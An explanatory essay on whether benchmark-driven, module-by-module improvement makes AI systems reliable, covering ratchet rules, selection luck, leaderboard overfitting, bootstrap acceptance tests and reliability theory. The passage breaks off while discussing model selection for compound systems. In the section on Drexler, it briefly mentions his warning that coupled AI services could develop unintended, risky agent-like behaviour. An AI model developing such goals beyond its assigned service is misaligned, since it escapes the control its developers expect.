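# Improving AI Systems Module by Module: Separate Benchmarks and the Reliability of the Whole

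## Improving an AI system one part at a time

An AI system is modular if its developers can replace its parts one at a time without changing the rest. Each part, or module, has its own inputs and outputs. Software engineers have built systems this way for decades, and many AI products are modular too. A voice assistant, for example, may use one model to recognise speech and another to interpret the words. To improve a modular system, developers can test each module separately, keep every change that raises its score and discard every change that lowers it. They then expect the whole system to improve as its modules do, and perhaps to become reliable.

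A small question-answering system might have four modules: a router and three specialists, each built for one kind of task. The router reads each request and selects which specialist handles it. The search specialist finds facts, the calculation specialist does arithmetic, and the writing specialist composes the reply. If someone asks how densely populated Norway is, the router calls on the search specialist, which returns the country's population and area. The calculation specialist then divides the population by the area, and the writing specialist puts the result into a sentence.

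Each specialist has a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose the calculation specialist solves 910 of 1,000 test problems and no earlier version did better. Its benchmark frontier, the best score so far on that benchmark, is 91%. A developer tries three new versions in turn, which score 93%, 90% and 94%. She keeps the first and third and discards the second, so the frontier goes from 91% to 93%, stays there, and then rises to 94%. This rule is a ratchet because the frontier cannot fall. If *s*ₜ is the score of the version tried at step *t* and *r*ₜ is the frontier after that step, then *r*ₜ = max(*r*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ).

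That guarantee covers only one module on one test. The formula has no term for the other modules or for the user who asked about Norway. A local gain is a rise in a module's score on its own benchmark, and a system gain is a rise in the whole system's performance on its task. The case for improving AI part by part depends on local gains producing system gains, and on those gains making the system more reliable, meaning that it succeeds more consistently over repeated attempts and varied conditions.

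### Services and stitched-together specialists

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translating a text or steering a car. Much early writing had instead pictured a single agent with goals of its own. In Drexler's model, called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), high-level services use lower-level ones, and some only coordinate others. Drexler argues that if the collection also includes services that develop new services, it can cover an indefinitely wide range of tasks, and so amounts to general intelligence even though no single component has it. In an earlier talk, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he remarked that the C in CAIS plays the same role as the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

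Drexler argues for specialists partly because many areas of knowledge are largely separate. People can learn organic chemistry and financial management in parallel because the two subjects have little to do with each other, and he expects the same of machine learning. He also thinks that a narrow competence is often best learned outside the application that will use it. Children chase balls on playgrounds far more often than on roads, so a car that learned about people only by driving might never learn to expect this behavior. Finally, a stable product with a specific purpose is well suited to extensive testing before release. Drexler's example is a fleet of self-driving cars that sends its driving data to a central development process, which builds, tests and distributes an upgrade. This comes close to the ratchet, though he does not require that an upgrade raise a score before it is released.

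Drexler also sketches how a router might work at scale. A learned model would represent tasks and services as points in a high-dimensional space, with each task near the services suited to it, and the system would then look up the nearest service. He compares services to tiles. Broad services cover a large region of the space, and gaps mark services not yet built. The comparison suggests that a builder can replace one service without changing those around it. Drexler does not claim that good individual services are enough, though. He warns that coupled services could develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour, and he calls for more study of the conditions that prevent it.

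A shorter and blunter version of the idea appeared in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Its author is titotal, as Grilo (2024), in *titotal on AI risk scepticism*, records in a list of that writer's posts. The name is a pseudonym; in *The bullseye framework* titotal claims a doctorate and a job in computational physics, and disclaims expertise in machine learning. The 2023 post compares a future AI to a corporation, in which a manager AI contracts tasks out to specialist AIs. Its argument has three steps, which Grilo reproduces:

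1. Existing AI is already modular, because ordinary code surrounds every neural network.
2. In the near term, stitching specialist modules together gives far more impressive results than forcing one AI to do everything.
3. The trend could continue, since developers can tailor a specialist's architecture, goals and data to its field.

For the second step, titotal imagines automating video essays. Training a single network on a vast number of existing videos would probably produce garbled nonsense. Instead, ChatGPT could write the script, a voice program could read it aloud and an image generator could illustrate it. In chess, the ChatGPT of the time often made illegal moves. Stockfish, a dedicated chess engine, cannot make them because its programmers built in the rules. Passing the moves to Stockfish would take the combined system from worse than a beginner to better than any human player.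 Connecting ChatGPT to the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha similarly improved its arithmetic.

One objection is that a generalist will one day imitate every specialist, while no specialist can imitate the generalist. Titotal replies that using a specialist is more efficient. People could train themselves to do enormous sums in their heads, but hardly anyone bothers because calculators exist. Likewise, a very capable general AI that had to win a chess game might just run Stockfish. Titotal concedes that a rigid division into modules may rule out an approach that a generalist would eventually have found, and that skill in one field may transfer to another, as the architecture for playing Go transferred to chess.

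Some of these examples are out of date. The leading general models can now do basic addition, and a single model does much of the writing, image and mathematical work for which the post proposed separate programs. A commenter on *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that one might have expected different AIs for different skills over the past five years, but frontier models lead at nearly everything. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but Drexler's view has moved in the same direction. He once envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but has since granted that one general technology, the large language model, can provide many distinct services. He adds that developers still adapt general models to particular roles through further training and prompts, and that the adapted versions perform better and cost less.

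So general models now do the manager's job and much of the specialists' work. The calculator argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on the generalist being unable to do sums. In *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, a survey of systems with several interacting components, Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025) report that such systems typically outperform a language model alone. They cite a language model that tackles Olympiad-level mathematics with the help of a symbolic solver. Some writers want more specialisation than this. Marcus, in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, urges the industry to concentrate on narrow tools for particular problems, and cites Waymo and Google DeepMind as positive examples. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, expect deep scientific breakthroughs to come from groups of AI agents rather than a single superintelligent one, though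 their reason is the diversity of the agents' approaches and not a division of labour.

### Three things that "modular" can mean

The word covers designs that differ in what a developer can actually take out and replace.

In a pipeline, separate models pass their results to one another. The video-essay system is a pipeline, and so is a voice interface in which speech recognition feeds semantic interpretation. The models usually pass on something a person could inspect, such as a transcript or an image, so a developer can swap in any model that accepts the same input and produces the same kind of output. In Lee and colleagues' notation, which fits pipelines well, component *i* computes *Y*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ; Θᵢ). *Y*ᵢ is its output, and Θᵢ is everything adjustable about it, including a model's weights and a prompt's wording. Its input, *X*ᵢ, joins the outputs of all the components that currently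 feed it. The notation represents a router by letting the active connections vary with the request.

A mixture-of-experts model divides a single neural network into parts. For each piece of input, a small component called the router activates a few sub-networks, the "experts", from a larger pool. Drexler describes a 2017 translation system that picked several experts from a pool of thousands for each fragment of a sentence, a design that allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. These experts had no assigned subjects. They specialised during training in peculiar features of syntax and meaning, so there is no obvious benchmark for each one. Experts trained separately are closer to replaceable modules. Microsoft's *Toward modular models* uses the name "MoErging" for methods in which contributors train experts independently and the router learns to choose among them only afterwards.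 The paper suggests that developers might then be able to remove or retrain a single expert, such as one trained on biased data, but says that substantial research is still needed to validate the benefits.

The remaining design surrounds one model with software, such as a web search tool, a code interpreter, a memory, or a retrieval component that looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. The software that manages all this is called the harness. A developer can improve this kind of system without changing the model, by rewriting a prompt or replacing the search tool. The calculation specialist in the Norway example might be a language model in a pipeline or a few lines of ordinary code in a harness, and the same benchmark could score either.

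These designs also differ in how hard it is to improve everything at once. Inside a single network, an error in the final answer yields a gradient, a set of small corrections that training can pass back through every layer. A web search or a code interpreter passes no gradient back, so Lee and colleagues survey other ways to improve the whole system, such as having a second language model criticise the final answer and suggest changes to each component. Their goal is still to optimise the whole system by choosing the Φ that maximises the average of μ(Φ(*q*), *m*) over a set of requests *q*, where μ scores the system's answer and *m* holds whatever is needed to judge it, such as the correct answer.

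A ratchet on each module replaces that goal with the easier one of raising the module's benchmark score. The developer replaces Θᵢ with a new version Θᵢ′ whenever *b*ᵢ(Θᵢ′) > *b*ᵢ(Θᵢ), where *b*ᵢ is the benchmark score of module *i*. The test is easy to run, and different teams can run theirs in parallel without consulting one another. But *b*ᵢ depends only on module *i*, so raising it may not raise μ, which depends on every module.

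### The argument in five premises

Neither Drexler nor titotal sets out the inference from better parts to a reliable whole as a formal argument. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Separability: a developer can change and test a module without changing the others.
2. Real gains: a higher benchmark score means better work on the inputs that the system supplies to the module.
3. Monotonicity: a better module, with the rest of the system fixed, never makes the system worse.
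4. Accumulation: gains made separately survive combination.
5. Reliability: higher averages mean more dependable behaviour, including behaviour that no benchmark measures.

The conclusion is that a system whose developers ratchet every module will become more reliable. The argument needs all five premises because each supports a step that the other four do not. The Norway system shows what could go wrong at each step.

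Without separability, the ratchet's recorded scores become unreliable. Suppose the calculation and writing specialists share some of their weights. A developer adjusts those weights and keeps the change because the calculation score rises. The change also alters the writing specialist, but its recorded score still comes from the old version.

The premise of real gains is that a higher test score means the specialist does its job better. The calculation specialist could improve from 91% to 94% by getting better at long division, even though most of the requests it receives involve converting units. Its inputs come from the search specialist as well as from users, so they may include footnotes, rounded figures or the wrong year, which a clean set of test problems doesn't contain.

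A system can get worse even when the improvement to one part is real. For example, a new search specialist may find fuller and more relevant documents for the requests that users send. The writing specialist, which did well with short extracts, then misses the key figure in the longer text and gets more replies wrong. This would not happen if monotonicity held, because each specialist still performs at least as well as before on the input it used to receive.

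Accumulation is a stronger requirement than monotonicity. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 requests correctly. A new search specialist alone raises that to 76 because it stops returning outdated figures. A new writing specialist alone raises it to 75 because it detects outdated figures and leaves them out. Together they would reach 81 if their gains added up, but they reach only 76 if the search specialist already fixes every failure that the writing specialist does. This result is consistent with monotonicity, since neither change made the system worse. Monotonicity therefore doesn't guarantee that the total gain from fifty kept improvements will be close to the sum of their separate gains.

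The reliability premise concerns consistency across repeated attempts, which an average doesn't measure. Suppose the system used to answer the same 80 of 100 questions correctly every time, and after many improvements it answers each of the 100 correctly with probability 0.88, independently on each attempt. Its average has risen from 80% to 88%. But if someone asks every question ten times, the old system gets 80 of them right all ten times, while the new one does so for about 28, since 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28.

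Other behaviour doesn't affect the average at all. When the search specialist finds nothing, the writing specialist can report that or invent a plausible figure for the population of Norway. If the system can find the answer to every benchmark question, the benchmark never tests which it does, and a new version that invents figures more often can pass the ratchet with a higher score than the old one.

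## How kept gains accumulate, and when they are real

The ratchet is a short loop in which a variant of one module is proposed, scored, and kept if it beats the current version. The variants can come from any source, such as an engineer rewriting a prompt, a training run producing new weights, or a coding agent editing the software. The loop makes progress even if most variants fail, as long as some are better than the current version and the scores are accurate enough to identify them.

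### Why it pays to search each module separately

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses a story about two watchmakers to explain why stable partial results matter. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. Whenever Tempus answers the phone, his unfinished watch falls apart and he must start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work when a customer calls. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

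Simon's other example is closer to the ratchet. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so there are 100¹⁰ combinations, and a blind search would take fifty billion billion trials on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, a thief can set the dials one at a time, in about 50 trials per dial and 500 in all.

A module's benchmark is supposed to show that one part is right before the rest are, like the click of a dial in Simon's safe example. Unlike clicks, which are never wrong, benchmark scores contain errors. The correct setting of one dial also stays correct wherever the others stand, whereas the best version of a writing specialist may depend on which search specialist supplies its documents. Simon warned that the example may exaggerate how much searching the clicks save, because it treats every possible arrangement as equally probable.

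He also described the kind of system in which people can study the parts separately. In a nearly decomposable system, the interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible. He illustrated this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room will nearly match after a few hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building has almost the same temperature. Simon drew two general conclusions:

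- In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

Simon noted that very few conceivable systems have this property, but many natural and social ones do. If an AI system has it too, a developer who spends a week testing new search specialists can safely ignore their small effects on the rest of the system, but these effects may add up over fifty such weeks. For example, if each new search specialist returns slightly longer extracts, the writing specialist will eventually work on texts quite unlike those in its benchmark.

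In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark put a value on the freedom to change one part at a time. Their paper *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (2002) defines a module as "hidden" if decisions about it don't affect decisions in other modules. All designers must obey certain design rules so that the modules work together. In the Norway system, one such rule might fix the format in which the search specialist returns its figures. Within these rules, designers can replace a hidden module with a later, better version.

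Clark and Baldwin treat each chance to do so as a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to invest. A failed variant wastes only the work of building and testing it, because nobody has to install it. Variability is therefore valuable, since the more widely a module's variants differ in quality, the better the best one is likely to be.

Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, restate the model for replacing a module. Designers make *K* attempts in a given period, and only the best is a candidate to replace the current version. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, a paper on the same valuation method, writes *Q*(*k*) for the expected value of the best of *k* parallel attempts.

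A small calculation shows how much choosing each module separately can add. Suppose a system has four modules and its performance is the sum of their contributions. If we count each current module's contribution as zero and draw each new variant's contribution independently from a standard normal distribution, half the variants are improvements, and about one in six improves the system by more than 1.

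One team builds ten whole systems, each with four new modules, and keeps the best one. Each system's total is the sum of four draws, so its standard deviation is √4 = 2. Since *Q*(10) ≈ 1.54 for standard normal draws, the best of the ten gains about 2 × 1.54 ≈ 3.1 on average.

Another team tests the same 40 variants module by module and keeps the best of ten for each module. It gains 1.54 on each of the four modules, or about 6.2 in total. The team that tests whole systems gains less because it must accept or reject each set of four variants together, so it may lose an excellent search specialist that was grouped with a poor writing specialist. It would need to test more than 500 whole systems to gain 6.2.

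With *J* modules, choosing each module separately gains *J* × *Q*(*K*), while choosing among whole systems gains √*J* × *Q*(*K*). Choosing separately therefore gains √*J* times as much, which is twice as much with four modules and five times as much with 25.

Extra attempts bring diminishing returns. The best of ten variants gains 1.54 on average, the best of 20 gains 1.87, and the best of 100 gains 2.51. A ratchet can do better by starting each new round from the version it kept in the last one. If the next ten variants are again as likely to help as to harm, the module gains another 1.54. That assumption becomes less plausible as the module improves and fewer helpful changes remain.

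Modularity also has costs. Gamba and Fusari write the net benefit of splitting a design into *J* modules as

*V* − Σ*C*ⱼ − *C*ₛ(*J*),

where *V* is the increase in the design's value, *C*ⱼ is the cost of creating module *j*, and *C*ₛ(*J*) is the cost of working out the design rules. This last cost usually rises with the number of modules. If the total is negative, the designers should leave the old design alone.

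Splitting a system too finely can also stop it from improving. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* finds in a simulation that too much integration slows adaptation and can lock in an inferior design, but that modules that are too fine make the design cycle without improving. Such cycling could happen if two closely related decisions were in different modules and each team kept undoing the other's work.

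### Gains that come from luck

The calculation of 3.1 and 6.2 assumed that the developers could see exactly how good each variant was. In practice they see only its score on a limited number of test items. If a module answers 70% of all possible questions correctly, its score on a random sample of 200 has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or about 3.2 percentage points, so scores of 67% and 73% would both be unremarkable.

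If a developer tests 20 variants that are all exactly this good, and the errors in their scores are independent, the highest score will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 6 points, above the true value. She installs a version that scored 76% and records a six-point gain, but the module is no better than before. If this happens with all four specialists in the Norway system, the records will show four large gains even though the system has not improved for users.

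Independent errors are the worst case. If every variant answers the same 200 questions, an unusually easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't favor any one variant. If the errors of any two variants have correlation *ρ*, the expected inflation is √(1 − *ρ*) times what it would be with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it from 6 points to 3.

Usually the variants do differ in quality, and the apparent gain is part skill and part luck. Let *σ*² be the variance of the variants' true quality and *e*² the variance of the error in their scores. If both follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's apparent gain that is real is

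*σ*² / (*σ*² + *e*²).

Suppose the current version's accuracy is known to be 70%, and the true accuracies of ten variants vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 2 points. On a test of 200 items, the best-scoring variant will appear to gain about 5.9 points, of which only 1.6 are real. On a test of 2,000 items, it will appear to gain 3.5 points, of which 2.7 are real. Because the larger test shows a smaller gain even though the real improvement is greater, a team judged by its reported gains has a reason to prefer the small test.

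Luck also affects later rounds, because each new variant has to beat the best recorded score. Suppose a version with a true accuracy of 70% set the record by scoring 76%. A variant with a true accuracy of 73% has about one chance in six of beating that record on a fresh sample of 200 items, so the developer will probably discard a real improvement because an earlier version was lucky. She can avoid this by retesting the current version alongside each new variant.

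### Repeated use of one test

So far the developer has chosen her variants without looking at earlier scores, which lets a moderately large test accurately score a great many of them. If *k* variants are fixed in advance and the test has *n* items, the probability that any of the scores is off by more than *ε* is at most 2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*). By this formula, about 1,340 items are enough to keep all the errors for 20 variants within 5 points with 95% probability. For 2,000 variants, about 2,260 items are enough, which is less than twice as many.

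The formula no longer applies once earlier scores influence the next variant. Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in *The Ladder*, which looks at machine learning competitions such as those on Kaggle. Participants repeatedly submit predictions, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. The correct answers stay hidden, but every score reveals a little about them.

Blum and Hardt describe a way to raise a benchmark score without learning anything about the subject. A participant submits *k* lists of random guesses to *n* yes-or-no questions, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each question. The kept lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With probability 2/3, the combined list beats 50% by at least an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*).

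One experiment had 12,000 hidden answers, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The combined list had a strongly inflated score on those 4,000 and was right about half the time on the other 8,000. A developer can do something similar in good faith if she tries many small changes to a prompt and merges the ones that happened to raise the score.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is an algorithm called the Ladder. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by more than a fixed margin *η*, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of *η*. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score. The participant can no longer tell which of her random lists were slightly better than chance. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the published score can improve at most about 1/*η* times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the hidden answers.

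With a suitable margin and with high probability, the maximum error of the published best score is at most proportional to (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with √*k*. If *k*, the number of submissions, rises from 100 to 10,000, √*k* grows tenfold, while the cube root of log *k* grows by only about a quarter. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log *k* / *n*).

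The guarantee is weak for small benchmarks. With 200 items, (1/*n*)^(1/3) is 0.17, or 17 percentage points, before including the logarithm and the constant. But this is a worst-case bound, and the Ladder did much better in experiments. Blum and Hardt tested a version that needs no preset margin. For each submission, it calculates *s*, the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences from the best earlier submission, and requires an improvement of more than *s*/√*n*. This is roughly a significance test at the 0.15 level. They call the test mainly heuristic, since the submissions depend on earlier results and the algorithm applies it many times without correction. Even so, it showed only a small bias under an attack they had adapted to exploit it.

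When 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality were replayed, the Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's own, and the few changes among the top ten were not statistically significant. The competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does no harm in such a contest, but not that the contest needed it.

The ratchet resembles the Ladder in that both keep only the best score so far. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a test only to check whether their latest version scores well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. They suggest this may explain why overfitting is sometimes mild even after heavy use of a test. The comparison fails if the developer reads every score to a decimal place or studies the individual items her module got wrong, because she then learns far more about the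 test than the Ladder would reveal.

Sharing a test between teams also weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one participant holds *M* accounts, the Ladder needs a number of test items proportional to *M*/*ε*³, ignoring logarithmic factors, to keep the error within *ε*. Five teams that work on the same module and share their results are much like one participant with five accounts, so they would need about five times as many items as a single team.

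### Stricter rules for keeping a change

A developer can guard against luck by keeping a variant only when the evidence for it is strong. *Learning from Research* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule in ScholarEvolve, a program that improves the harness around a fixed language model. A coding agent uses techniques from research papers to rewrite one of the harness's five modules, such as its memory or tool interface, while the other four stay the same. ScholarEvolve then tests the new versions, separately and in combination, on the same tasks as the current harness. It installs the version with the highest average only if the lower end of a paired bootstrap interval for the gain is above zero.

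To compute such an interval, the program subtracts the old score from the new one on each task. It then randomly samples these differences with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set, and records the sample's average. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form a 95% interval.

Pairing, or testing both versions on the same problems, measures the difference between them much more precisely. Suppose the old calculation specialist solves 140 of 200 problems and the new one solves 148. Both solve 135 and both fail 47, so the new version alone solves 13 and the old version alone solves 5. If the scores came from separate sets of 200 problems, the difference of 4 percentage points would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The paired standard error is about 2.1 points, because the versions get the same result on 182 problems.

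The decision is still close. The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 8.1 points, so the rule rejects the new version. With a 90% interval, which starts at about 0.5, the rule would accept it.

The rule therefore discards many real gains. If the new version is truly 4 points better and the standard error is 2.1, the 95% rule rejects it about half the time. It rejects a true gain of 2 points about five times in six. A module that could improve in two-point steps may not improve at all unless the developer uses a larger test.

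The rule doesn't eliminate luck either. A version that is no better than the current one has a 2.5% chance of passing. If a developer tests 20 such versions and their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. ScholarEvolve has a related problem, because it applies the test to the highest scorer among many candidates, and the interval doesn't account for that selection.

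This is one reason to measure the final gain on tasks not used in the search. Yang and colleagues divided AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, into 90 tasks for finding weaknesses, 57 for choosing between versions, and two test sets of 168 and 417 tasks for the final report. With the language model Qwen3.5-27B, combining five new modules raised the completion rate on the 57 selection tasks from 67.8% to 84.8%, a gain of 17.0 points. The gains on the two test sets were 12.4 and 14.0 points. With GPT-5.4-mini, the gain was 11.1 points on the selection tasks and 5.3 and 9.5 on the test sets.

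Selection would shrink the gain in this way, but the differences between the sets' tasks could also contribute. Most of the improvement remained, even on the larger test set, which required apps absent from the search. Yang and colleagues note that some other work lacks this check. Two earlier methods for improving harnesses, Meta Harness and AHE, reported gains on the same 89 tasks that guided their searches.

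A strict rule for keeping new versions can discard the best one. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed the decisions about which agent versions to keep in 16 pools, produced by four improvement methods with two harnesses on two benchmarks. The best version survived in 15 pools under the methods' original rules, but in only six under a stricter rule that required a higher average success rate and limited the average loss on tasks to 0.05 relative to the current version.

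This rule differed from the bootstrap test. The comparison somewhat favors the looser rules, since a rule that keeps many versions is more likely to keep the best one. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for the number of versions kept, the strict rule did worse with one harness and better with the other. It did better there because it sometimes kept only the original agent, which was the best version.

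How strict the rule should be depends on the consequences of a mistake. If variants are on average as good as the current version and switching has no downside, the version with the highest score on a common test is always the best choice, even if its score was probably lucky. A strict rule would then make the reported gains more trustworthy but leave the module worse on average. A strict rule is more useful when most variants are worse than the current version, or when each change carries risks that the score doesn't measure. A developer can also save promising rejected variants and test them again on new items.

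### Real gains that do not help in use

A large test and a careful rule can show that a module has improved on the kind of items in its benchmark, but users may still see no benefit.

One reason is that benchmark items don't match actual requests. Suppose half the items in the calculation benchmark are long divisions and half are unit conversions, but 90% of the requests that reach the specialist are conversions. A new version raises accuracy on divisions from 88% to 98% but lowers it on conversions from 94% to 90%.

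| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Long division | 88% | 98% |
| Unit conversion | 94% | 90% |
| Benchmark (half of each) | 91% | 94% |
| Actual requests (10% division, 90% conversion) | 93.4% | 90.8% |

The benchmark score rises by 3 points while accuracy in use falls by 2.6 points. A larger sample with the same mix of requests would only measure the three-point gain more precisely. The developer needs to record which requests the specialist actually receives and draw her test items from those. She must keep doing this as the other modules change, because they partly determine which requests reach the specialist. The same mismatch can arise in a vision pipeline, where one model works on the output of another.

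Wang and colleagues found a similar reversal between two coding benchmarks. Four methods each modified MiniSWE, an agent with an editable harness, using tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. The four resulting agents' success rates on that benchmark, averaged over eight attempts per task, were 1.8 to 4.4 points higher than the original agent's. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark not used in the search, all four did worse than the original, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. But when the same methods used banking tasks to modify MiniSWE, all four agents had higher average success rates on a related benchmark. These results show that gains can be specific to one benchmark, but they don't show how often this happens to a single module, because the experiments tested whole agents and the changes were often broad.

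A benchmark may also reward something that users don't need. Yang and colleagues audited every failed attempt by the Qwen agent on the AppWorld test sets, before and after the harness improved. Total failures fell from 787 to 549. Failures due to an invalid response format fell from 492 to 206, while violations of the task's constraints fell only from 91 to 89 and incomplete retrieval of information from 77 to 70.

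So the new harness was much better at delivering answers in the required form, but hardly better at following constraints or gathering all the evidence. Correct formatting is a real benefit when another program reads the agent's output, but a person might have understood many of the badly formatted answers anyway, so the rise in the completion rate overstates the benefit to her. An average can also hide losses on particular tasks. All 16 improved agents in Wang and colleagues' study failed some tasks that the original agent had completed.

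A benchmark stops being useful for selection when the current version already solves nearly everything in it. On the telecom part of τ²-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, Yang and colleagues' starting agent with Qwen succeeded in 96.7% of attempts. ScholarEvolve raised this to 98.1%, a gain of 1.4 points, when the standard deviation between evaluation runs was about 1 point. With GPT-5.4-mini, ScholarEvolve raised the success rate by 9.2 points from a starting rate of 72.7%. The Qwen agent may have improved just as much in some other way, but its score could rise by at most 3.3 points.

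Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the highest score a module can get by being right. If 10 of the 200 answers in the key are wrong, a module that always gives the correct answer scores 95%. To reach 96%, a module must match at least two of the wrong answers. Once a module's score is close to 95%, keeping only the versions that score higher can start to favor those that reproduce the benchmark's mistakes over those that are right.

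## When a better part guarantees a better whole

Improving a module on the requests it receives may not improve the system around it. The premise of monotonicity is that the improvement at least never makes the system worse. Reliability engineers, who study how machines fail, have proved this for a large class of systems, under conditions that hold for many machines but only sometimes for AI systems.

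### Coherent systems

In the simplest version of the theory, each part of a system either works or fails. A structure function, *φ*, gives the state of the whole system for every combination of working and failed parts. Hellmich (2016), in *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures*, calls a system coherent if repairing a part never makes the system fail and every part affects the system's state in at least one combination.

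A series system works only if all its parts work, and a parallel system works if at least one does. The specialists in the Norway system form a series if a reply is correct only when all three do their jobs. Two search tools are in parallel if the system can use whichever one finds the figure. If part *i* works with probability *p*ᵢ and the parts fail independently, the system's reliability *h* is

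- in series, *h* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ
- in parallel, *h* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Reliability here means only the probability that the system works, which is narrower than consistency over repeated attempts and varied conditions. In an example from *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021), three independent components with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96 are connected in series. The system's reliability is about 0.903, lower than that of any component.

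The proof of monotonicity is short. Let *h*₁ be the system's reliability if part *i* is certain to work, and *h*₀ its reliability if part *i* is certain to fail. Then

*h* = *p*ᵢ*h*₁ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*h*₀ = *h*₀ + *p*ᵢ(*h*₁ − *h*₀).

In a coherent system, repairing a failed part never breaks the system, so *h*₁ is never less than *h*₀. Therefore, if *p*ᵢ rises while the other probabilities stay fixed, *h* either rises linearly or stays the same.

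The slope of that line, *h*₁ − *h*₀, is the part's Birnbaum importance, which the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum introduced in the late 1960s. It equals the probability that the part is decisive, meaning that the system works if the part works and fails if the part fails. (A measure by Barlow and Proschan uses the distribution of each part's lifetime instead, which matters more for parts that wear out than for software.)

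Suppose three modules in series succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, so the system succeeds with probability 0.405. The weak module's importance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and each strong module's is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Raising the weak module's success rate by 0.09 therefore raises the system's by 0.073, while the same gain in a strong module raises it by 0.041. The two gains look the same size on the modules' own benchmarks. Even if both strong modules became perfect, the system would still fail half the time.

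In other arrangements it is better to improve a strong module:

| Arrangement of the three modules | System before | Gain if the weak module improves by 0.09 | Gain if a strong module improves by 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series (all must work) | 0.405 | 0.073 | 0.041 |
| Majority (two must work) | 0.900 | 0.016 | 0.045 |
| Parallel (one must work) | 0.995 | 0.0009 | 0.0045 |

A module in a parallel system is decisive only when all the others fail. A strong module is decisive more often than a weak one, because the modules that must fail include the weak one. Hellmich recommends Birnbaum importance for deciding which components to spend money on to improve the whole system. A developer would also have to consider costs, since raising a module's reliability by 0.09 may be much cheaper from 0.5 than from 0.9.

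In a monotonic system, the gain from improving two modules together can be larger or smaller than the sum of the gains from improving each one alone. If the weak module and one strong module both improve by 0.09, the series system gains 0.121, slightly more than the sum of 0.113. The parallel system gains 0.0046, less than the sum of 0.0054.

### What the proof assumes

This guarantee holds only if the system is coherent. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) gives the example of a structure with a NOT gate, in which a working component can contribute to a system failure. An AI system has a similar structure if one module's errors cancel another's.

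The parts must also fail independently. According to *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (2024), Birnbaum's original measure for component lifetimes covered only independent components. Independence matters because an average success rate doesn't show which requests a module handles. Suppose a writing specialist can handle requests 1 to 80 out of 100, and the old search specialist can handle requests 1 to 70. Both succeed on requests 1 to 70, so the system answers 70 correctly. A new search specialist can handle requests 21 to 100. The search success rate rises from 70% to 80%, but both specialists now succeed only on requests 21 to 80, so the system answers 60 correctly. The system is still a coherent series, but it got worse because the new search specialist lost requests that the writing specialist can handle and mostly gained ones that the writing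 specialist can't.

A stricter kind of improvement avoids this problem. If the new version of a module succeeds on every request where the old one did, and the other modules perform as before, a coherent system cannot fail on any request it used to handle, whether or not the modules' failures are independent. A developer can check for this by comparing the two versions' results request by request. Perhaps few upgrades would pass, as none of Wang and colleagues' 16 improved agents would have.

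Finally, the other probabilities must stay fixed. This is a reasonable assumption for a machine with two pumps, since a new pump does not usually make the other one fail. But in an AI pipeline, a better search specialist that returns longer texts can make the writing specialist worse. If the search specialist's success rate rises from 0.80 to 0.88 and the writing specialist's falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the system's rate falls from 0.72 to 0.704.

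### Choosing a model for each module

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, state conditions that deal with this kind of dependence. They study systems in which every module is a call to a language model and the developer has to decide which model each module should use. With ten candidate models and six modules there are a million combinations. Their program, LLMSelector, avoids testing them all by choosing a model for one module at a time. Their analysis assumes that:

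- System performance is a monotone function of the modules' performance.
- Each module's ranking of the candidate models is the same whatever models the other modules use.
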